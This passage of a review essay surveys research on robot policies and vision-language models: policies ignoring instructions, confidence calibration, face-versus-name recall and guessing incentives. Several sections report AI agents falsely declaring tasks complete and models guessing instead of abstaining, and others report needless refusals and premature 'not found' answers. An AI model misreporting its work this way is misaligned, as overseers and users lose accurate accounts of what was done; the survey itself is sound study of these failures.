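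Newer systems perform better under these changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% across the seven changes. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% and 80.03%, without extra training for the changes. All these LIBERO results come from simulation.

### When the picture overrides the instruction

In earlier sections, expectations learned from text often outweighed the picture. Robot policies can have the opposite problem and ignore their written instructions. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO's object tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to keep fetching the soup.

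Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this on three policies in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They first ran the ordinary tasks with and without instructions. They then gave new instructions in the familiar scenes, which the robot could in principle carry out, and recorded whether it did the new task or the one it had practised there. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction, new task done | New instruction, old task done |
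|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects or several steps, so lack of skill explains part of the fourth column, but it can't explain the last column, where the robot competently did something nobody had asked for. The arm seems to move toward the old task's object when it is present. When Fang and colleagues removed that object from one set of scenes, success on the same new instructions rose from 20.0% to 40.0%.

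The likely cause is that the training data made the instruction redundant. If a scene always comes with the same task, a policy can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction. One group of LIBERO tasks shares a single scene, so only the instruction tells them apart, and success without instructions was 3% to 10%. The problem also appears outside LIBERO. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions for 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

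Fang and colleagues also found the habit in a real robot arm. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical cups, the arm had mostly practised taking the middle one. It reached for the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one. On four of the alternative tasks, success rose from 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations to 22 of 40 with two demonstrations of each. A little variety in the training data therefore improved success considerably, although ten trials per task is a small sample.

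Their remedy mirrors contrastive decoding. Instead of discounting what a model would say without the picture, it discounts what the robot would do without the instruction:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Here $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the movements computed with and without the instruction, and $\omega$, which is 1.5 for $\pi_{0.5}$, multiplies the instruction's effect. The better version takes $a_{\text{without}}$ from a separate policy trained without instructions. It raised success on the new simulated instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, and average success on the real robot by 17.2 points.

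### An instruction can trigger a habit too

The picture doesn't always override the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six policies for a different object in a familiar simulated scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to where the scene's original target had stood, as the account above predicts. The other three, all from the $\pi$ family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, even if it was no longer there. The instruction changed their movement by triggering recall of a location, much as recognising an animal seems to trigger recall of its usual number of legs.

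$\pi_{0.5}$ apparently registers where the object really is. When the researchers moved an object, the model's attention from the object's name shifted to its new position in the image. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. One runs through the image, where the model matches the object's name with what the camera shows, and the other runs directly from the words to the movement. The arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts with neither route blocked, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked.

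This is stronger evidence than attention alone, because each block changed where the arm went. The direct route was also hardly needed in the original scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts without it. Both routes sent the arm to the same place during training, so nothing in training favored the one that depends on the camera.

Zhang and colleagues turned the two blocks into a correction. If $v$ is the movement the model computes, $v_g$ the part that disappears when the route through the image is blocked, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked, the corrected movement is

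$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

The correction raised success on one group of tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. It did not help the model with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name had not drawn the model's attention to the right object. So the same wrong movement can come from a habit that overrides the image or from a failure to find the object.

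### Does acting correct the error?

A robot that reaches for the wrong place soon receives new images, including close-ups if it has a camera on its wrist. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that these images help mainly over short distances, so they can help to adjust a grasp but may not redirect an arm that has set off towards the wrong place. $\pi_{0.5}$ reached every object moved by less than 20 centimetres, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30 centimetres. For $\pi_0$, which showed no sign of locating the named object, the figures were 42.5% and zero. The part of the model that computes movements attended less to the target when the gripper was further from it.

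Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, gave eight policies instructions that were impossible to carry out in the simulated scene. When the instruction named an absent object, the policies still completed the original task 64% of the time on average, compared with 90% when the instruction was valid. In tasks that a policy completed under a valid instruction but failed under any kind of impossible one, the arm still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original target.

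Telling the policies to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. It lowered $\pi_0$-FAST's completion of the original task under impossible instructions by 20.8 points, but it also lowered success on valid instructions by 38.8 points. This is unsurprising, since these policies output only movements and have no way to reject an instruction. *RationalVLA* (2025) adds an output for doing so, but such an option can also make a robot give up too soon. In *VLN-NF* (2026), an agent has to explore a place to determine that an object is missing, and agents with a simple "not found" option sometimes chose it before they had searched properly.

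Language-model planners can at least reconsider a plan in words. In HEAL, Chakraborty and colleagues told models that their plan was inconsistent with the scene. This reduced Llama 3 8B's rate of mentioning absent objects when everything was missing only from 66.5% to 59.1%, while naming the absent objects reduced it to 25.4%. But naming them required already knowing which objects were absent, and a robot would have to find this out for itself.

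*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback on individual actions also improves a model's final report. In 1,000 simulated household episodes, 20 models received only camera images and had to end each episode with a report on the outcome. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both achieved the right result in about 40% of episodes. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, often because it carried on until it ran out of steps. When the researchers added signals about whether each action had worked, most models completed more tasks, but reporting improved only in models whose reports already tended to match the real outcome.

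### Declaring the job done

False reports of success persist in much newer models. In *RoboARCade* (2026), agents built on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models ended many episodes because they judged the task complete. They were wrong in 33% of these cases in the best set-up (20 of 60) and 63% in the worst (15 of 24). Agents were more accurate in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where 88% to 98% of their explicit claims of success were correct in three set-ups.

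The difficulty of the tasks could account for much of this difference. If an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of episodes and always says so, and also claims success in a share $f$ of its failures, the share of its success claims that are false is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,f}{s + (1-s)\,f}$$

If $f$, the share of failures that end in a claim of success, is 50%, then 11% of an agent's claims of success are false when it succeeds 80% of the time, and 54% are false when it succeeds 30% of the time. $f$ is therefore a better measure of the agent's tendency to claim success after failing. In *ICLWorld* (2026), $f$ was 24% for GPT-6 Astra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In one failed run, GPT-6 Astra repeatedly tried to re-grasp a block that hadn't settled into its box, then gave up and said that it couldn't correct the position. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared an unfinished task complete.

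*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 control robots, both in simulation and in 650 episodes on real robots. Changing only the commands available to the models raised Claude's success rate in simulation from 45% to 81%. Real robots needed more chances to correct small errors during a task. The agents still often declared success when the failure was observable, and checking each action didn't guarantee that the whole task was complete.

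A separate model could check the result, but such judges are unreliable on some tasks. *FailBench* (2026) tested them on 2,197 recorded attempts from twelve real-world sources and two simulated ones. They were reliable when they only had to see which object had moved. When success depended on physical contact, they performed close to chance (50%), and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that required precise contact. Five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

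*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) found a similar limit. Its specially trained judge scored 95.2% on new recordings of a familiar robot type. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, it ranked successes above failures about as well as the model it was based on (0.890 against 0.900, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). *Guardian* (2025), another trained judge, recognised 91% of successful actions but only 76% of failed ones, and would have passed the rest as successes.

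These mistakes can get back into training data. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) explains that developers usually label robot recordings automatically, using the robot's own success detector or a scripted check. If a failed attempt passes, it enters the training data as a good example, and the next policy learns to imitate it. In the paper's simulated tests, data from the robot's joints revealed almost all failed object handovers, but detecting failed insertions reliably also required a camera.

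## Whether an image makes the model's confidence more accurate

The errors in the previous sections would do less harm if the models were less confident when they made them. Researchers measure how well confidence matches accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bands by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band $m$. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, $n_m$, out of $n$ in all:

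$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model states 92% confidence in every answer, whether the picture is normal or altered. It is right about 92% of the normal pictures and 50% of the altered ones, close to the average accuracies in CounterCount. Its ECE is 0 on the normal pictures and 42 points on the altered ones. On an equal mix, it is right 71% of the time and its ECE is 21 points. If only one picture in ten is altered, its ECE is 4 points and it looks well calibrated. Neither pooled score reveals that all the calibration error comes from the altered pictures. Adjusting the model's confidence to match its pooled accuracy doesn't help either. If it stated 71% every time, its ECE on the equal mix would be 0, but it would be underconfident by 21 points on normal pictures and overconfident by 21 points on altered ones.

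This hypothetical model's confidence also doesn't help users pick out wrong answers, since a cut-off of 90% accepts every answer and a cut-off of 95% rejects them all. This weakness shows up in the model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Its AUROC is 50%, the same as random confidence scores would give.

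### Blurred, dark and missing pictures

A model's confidence can mean either the number it states when asked or the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared the two on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, at three strengths each. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, in per cent.

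| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99 | 49 | 92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93 | 57 | 96 |
| Strong glare | 87 | 69 | 91 |
| Moderately dark | 92 | 61 | 92 |
| Very dark | 22 | 68 | 62 |

Stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. On the very dark photographs, accuracy fell by 77 points, to about the level of guessing, while stated confidence fell by 2.9 points and average word probability by 5.7.

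Ferdous concludes that small models' probabilities contain information about their errors that is missing from their stated confidence, and recommends using the probabilities instead. The undamaged photographs are poor evidence for this, because 99% accuracy on 100 photographs means a single error. The next three rows contain roughly 7 to 13 errors each, and the probabilities do better in all three, so the advice is plausible for mildly damaged photographs.

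An image doesn't make every model's confidence more accurate. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's word probabilities gave a confidence of about 99.9% on practically every question in VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. This is partly because word probabilities also reflect how predictable the wording is. Once a model has written the first half of a dish's name, the second half is nearly certain, whatever the picture shows. *Don't Blink* (2026) raises the more basic objection that word probabilities can't distinguish an answer that came from the picture from one that came from a language prior.

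Larger models have similar trouble with damaged pictures. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to the part of the picture that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence computed from word probabilities stayed almost level. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. According to Ferdous, the models were overconfident throughout, their expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the damage increased, and those that refused more often were better calibrated.

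A model's confidence can even rise when the image is blank or missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on grading breast X-rays using the scale that radiologists use. The confidence of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, in its chosen grade was 57 with the real X-ray and 95 with a blank one or none. InternVL's rose from 18.5 to 57.6. This may be because a real X-ray contains evidence for several grades, whereas without it the model defaults to one grade. A doctor who relied on high confidence scores to decide which answers to accept would then be more likely to accept those given without a real X-ray.

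In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 13 models answered questions less accurately with irrelevant pictures, taken from other questions, than with no picture. There seems to be little evidence on whether such pictures also lower the models' confidence.

### The same problem as a picture and as text

A model that reads pictures less well than text should be less confident when it works from a picture. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with IsoBench, a set of problems that each exist as both an image and text. For example, a function appears as a graph or as an equation. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence, in percentage points.

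| Model | Problem as picture | Problem as text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 13.1 |
| o1 | 26.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 43.1 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3 78B | 41.2 | 19.8 |
| o4-mini | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| o3 | 3.7 | 8.1 |

Every model except o3 was less well calibrated on pictures than on text. The difference was largest in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-VL 72B's expected calibration error was 35.3 points for pictures and 0.8 for text. Xuan and colleagues explain that the models solved the text versions easily and did much worse on the pictures, but often stayed just as confident. Calibration therefore worsened mainly because accuracy fell, rather than because confidence rose.

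They suggest that o3 and o4-mini did better because these models can work with the image while they reason, for instance by cropping it. That may be right, but OpenAI made both models and hasn't published how it trained them, so something else in their training could be responsible.

Xuan and colleagues also tried to improve calibration by asking a model to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description before answering. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL 72B's ECE on pictures from 43.1 to 36.5 points and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so its average confidence fell only from about 97% to 93.5%. In that case, half of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence.

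Larger models are not reliably less overconfident. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B answered 80.3% of one set of medical image questions correctly, with an average confidence of 100.0%. Its AUROC was 50%, the same as the hypothetical model above. The 2-billion-parameter version was slightly less accurate and about equally overconfident. In the InternVL3 family, however, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 13.2 points in the smallest model to 4.6 in the largest.

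### A fact about a name and about a face

To answer a question about a person in a photograph, a model must recognise the person and then recall the fact. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) separated the two steps in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They collected pictures of 15,395 celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and first asked each model to name the subject. For the subjects it named correctly, they asked each question in two forms, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"

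LLaVA-1.5 7B recognised 925 subjects and correctly answered 45.3% of the questions about them when given the name, but only 27.6% when given the photograph. The loss was 12.1 points for the larger LLaVA-1.6 34B and 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL, which recognised 3,143 subjects. Since each model had recognised the subjects it was asked about, the loss was a failure to recall. A common mistake was to answer with the subject's own name, such as "Robin Williams" when asked for Robin Williams's spouse.

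*Too Late to Recall* compared 14 models with the language models inside them, again leaving out subjects that the model failed to recognise. Eleven of the 14 answered fewer questions from the photograph than their language models did from the name. The table shows some of the results with and without an instruction to reason first, as percentages of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 have no separate language model, so their name columns presumably come from the same model.

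| Model | Name | Photograph | Name, with reasoning | Photograph, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Some of the loss in the LLaVA and Pixtral models could come from forgetting during visual training, because the name and the photograph went to networks with different weights. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same model with the name and with the photograph.

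Both papers attribute the loss to the order in which a language model's layers process a question. When a question contains a name, the early layers retrieve facts about it at the position of the name, and later layers select the fact that the question asks for. A photograph contains no name, so the model must first identify the subject. If it does so only in its middle layers, it has already passed the layers that retrieve facts.

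Cohen and colleagues replaced a picture's internal vectors with those of a different subject at different points in LLaVA-1.5 7B's 32 layers. Swaps up to about layer 20 made the model name the new subject. Later swaps didn't affect its answer, so by then the subject's identity had already reached the words of the question, with only a dozen layers left. *Too Late to Recall* used probes and found that the subject's identity became readable only in the middle to late layers of three LLaVA models, but was readable throughout Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lose little or nothing.

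In the strongest test, the researchers took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its language model got right, and copied the output of the language model's early layers for the name into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, while copying the same output to random positions corrected 16%. Late recognition is therefore part of the cause, but most of the answers stayed wrong. Reasoning helps because once the model has written the subject's name, the name passes through the early layers like any other word in its input. In the table, reasoning closed the gap for both Pixtral models and GPT-4o.

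A newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, still does slightly worse with photographs than with names. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested it on two sets of difficult questions. It answered 6% and 11% correctly when shown a photograph of the subject, and 8% and 14% when given the name. The gain was small even though the model could name only 35% and 47% of the subjects. It probably recognised the subjects it could answer the most questions about, and it couldn't answer most of the questions in either form.

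### When a guess costs nothing

In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested recognition alone, with no further fact to recall. They asked models for the exact names of plants, buildings, vehicles and other things in 3,500 pictures. A general answer such as "dog" counted as wrong if the picture showed a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the late-2025 and early-2026 models they tested, got 47.4% right. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports that Gemini stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 85% of cases, so its average confidence must have been at least 81%, about 33 points above its accuracy. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that Kimi K2.5, which comes from the same company as the test, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of any model, at 37.9 points.

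Models also rarely declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro declined for 0.6% of the pictures and Qwen3-VL-235B for none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this kind of behaviour on training and tests that reward guessing. Most influential tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than abstaining and may score higher. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

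A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains text models with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a loss of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda = 9$ when it is more than 90% sure.

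None of this arithmetic depends on whether the question is about text or a picture, and two OpenAI models on WorldVQA show the effect (in per cent):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 59.2 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 66.6 | 5.4 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were almost equally accurate on the questions they answered. GPT-5.2 has the higher headline score because it answered more often, which gave it 3.5 points more right answers and 7.4 points more wrong ones. Subtracting half a right answer for each wrong one would put GPT-5.1 ahead.

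Zhou and colleagues also report an F-score meant to discourage reckless guessing. Their figures match the formula $F = 2c/(1+a)$, where $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $a$ is the share attempted. Under this formula, another guess raises the score if its chance of being right exceeds $F/2$. GPT-5.1 has an F-score of 26.7%, so its threshold is about 13%, and guesses that are very likely to be wrong can still raise its score.

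Questions about pictures may reward guessing even more than questions about text, because models can answer so many of them correctly from memory.

The comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 doesn't show that test scores caused the change in behaviour, because OpenAI may have changed the training for other reasons. The best evidence for a causal link comes from text. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards makes language models excessively confident in wrong answers. Evidence from images also suggests a causal link, since gpt-5-thinking invented chart readings less often after OpenAI rewarded it for admitting that something was missing.

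### Training a model to state its doubts

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state one confidence for what they see, $c_{\text{vis}}$, and another for their reasoning, $c_{\text{reas}}$. The overall confidence $\Phi$ is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value. If a model is 90% sure of its reasoning but only 30% sure of what it sees, $\Phi$ is 45%. Leaving out the weights, the reward is

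$$R = y - (\Phi - y)^2 - (c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2, \qquad \Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term rewards honesty, because its average is smallest when $\Phi$ equals the true chance of being right. The last term needs some measure $s$ of how well the model saw the picture, and nobody had labelled that. Xiao and colleagues computed it from the model itself. It is high if hiding 80% of the picture greatly changes the probabilities of the words in the model's description, and if the model had few close alternatives for those words. Like $\Delta$ in the first section, $s$ can also be high for a confident misreading.

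After training on 12,000 examples, the average ECE over 13 tests fell from 42.1 to 9.8 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 40.1 to 7.1 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy also rose by 21 and 15 points, which would have reduced overconfidence even if the models' stated confidence had not changed. The best competing method, which Xiao and colleagues ran under the same settings, is a fairer comparison. For the smaller model, it reached an ECE of 16.7 points with accuracy only 2.3 points lower, so most of the remaining 6.9-point improvement in ECE came from more accurate confidence.

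A low ECE still doesn't mean that the model checks its answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of what these models had written before stating their confidence. When they substituted a different description of the picture, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's confidence hardly changed in 82–90% of comparisons, against about 40% for the original model. When they blocked each model's attention to everything it had written, the trained model's confidence rose by 1.2 points on average, while the original model's fell by 4.3.

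The swapped descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model could still see the picture and the answer stayed the same, so its confidence had little reason to change. But its confidence also hardly changed in 78–89% of comparisons when Yang and colleagues replaced the answer, and two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both have a 90% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. That would explain why its AUROC rose from about 52% to 76%, since hard questions produce more errors, but confidence based on difficulty wouldn't show that the model had misread a particular picture.

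Other methods train directly on damaged pictures. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added noise of increasing strength to the relevant object and taught the model to state lower confidence as the noise increased. They report better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Du and colleagues reward a model for being more confident with the clean picture than with a noisy copy, and for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. Their full system gained 8.8% on four tests, but it also uses a separate expert model to criticise and vote on the answers, so the gain is weak evidence for the effect of calibration alone.

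Confidence is most useful if a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. *HumblePRM* (2026) rewards a model separately for describing the picture accurately and for judging whether the description is enough to support a conclusion. With this training, Qwen3.5 2B abstained more often on ambiguous pictures, and its accuracy on clear ones remained competitive with ordinary training. *Dr. No* (2026) found that simply instructing a model to reply "unanswerable" when the picture didn't contain the answer helped on unanswerable questions but also led to needless refusals on answerable ones.

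Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an instruction makes a model decline 60% of the unanswerable questions it used to answer, along with 5% of the answerable ones, all of which it would have answered correctly. In a test where half the questions are unanswerable, the instruction prevents 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and loses 2.5 right ones. If only 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, it prevents 3 wrong answers per 100 and loses almost 5 right ones.

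One way to reduce this drawback is to let the model look again before it abstains. In *SAVOR* (2026), a model gives a confidence score for each object, count or position it mentions. If a score is low, the model crops and enlarges part of the picture once before it answers or abstains. This can help with a small logo, but not with a photograph that is too dark to show the food. It also helps only if the model's confidence falls when it has misread the picture.
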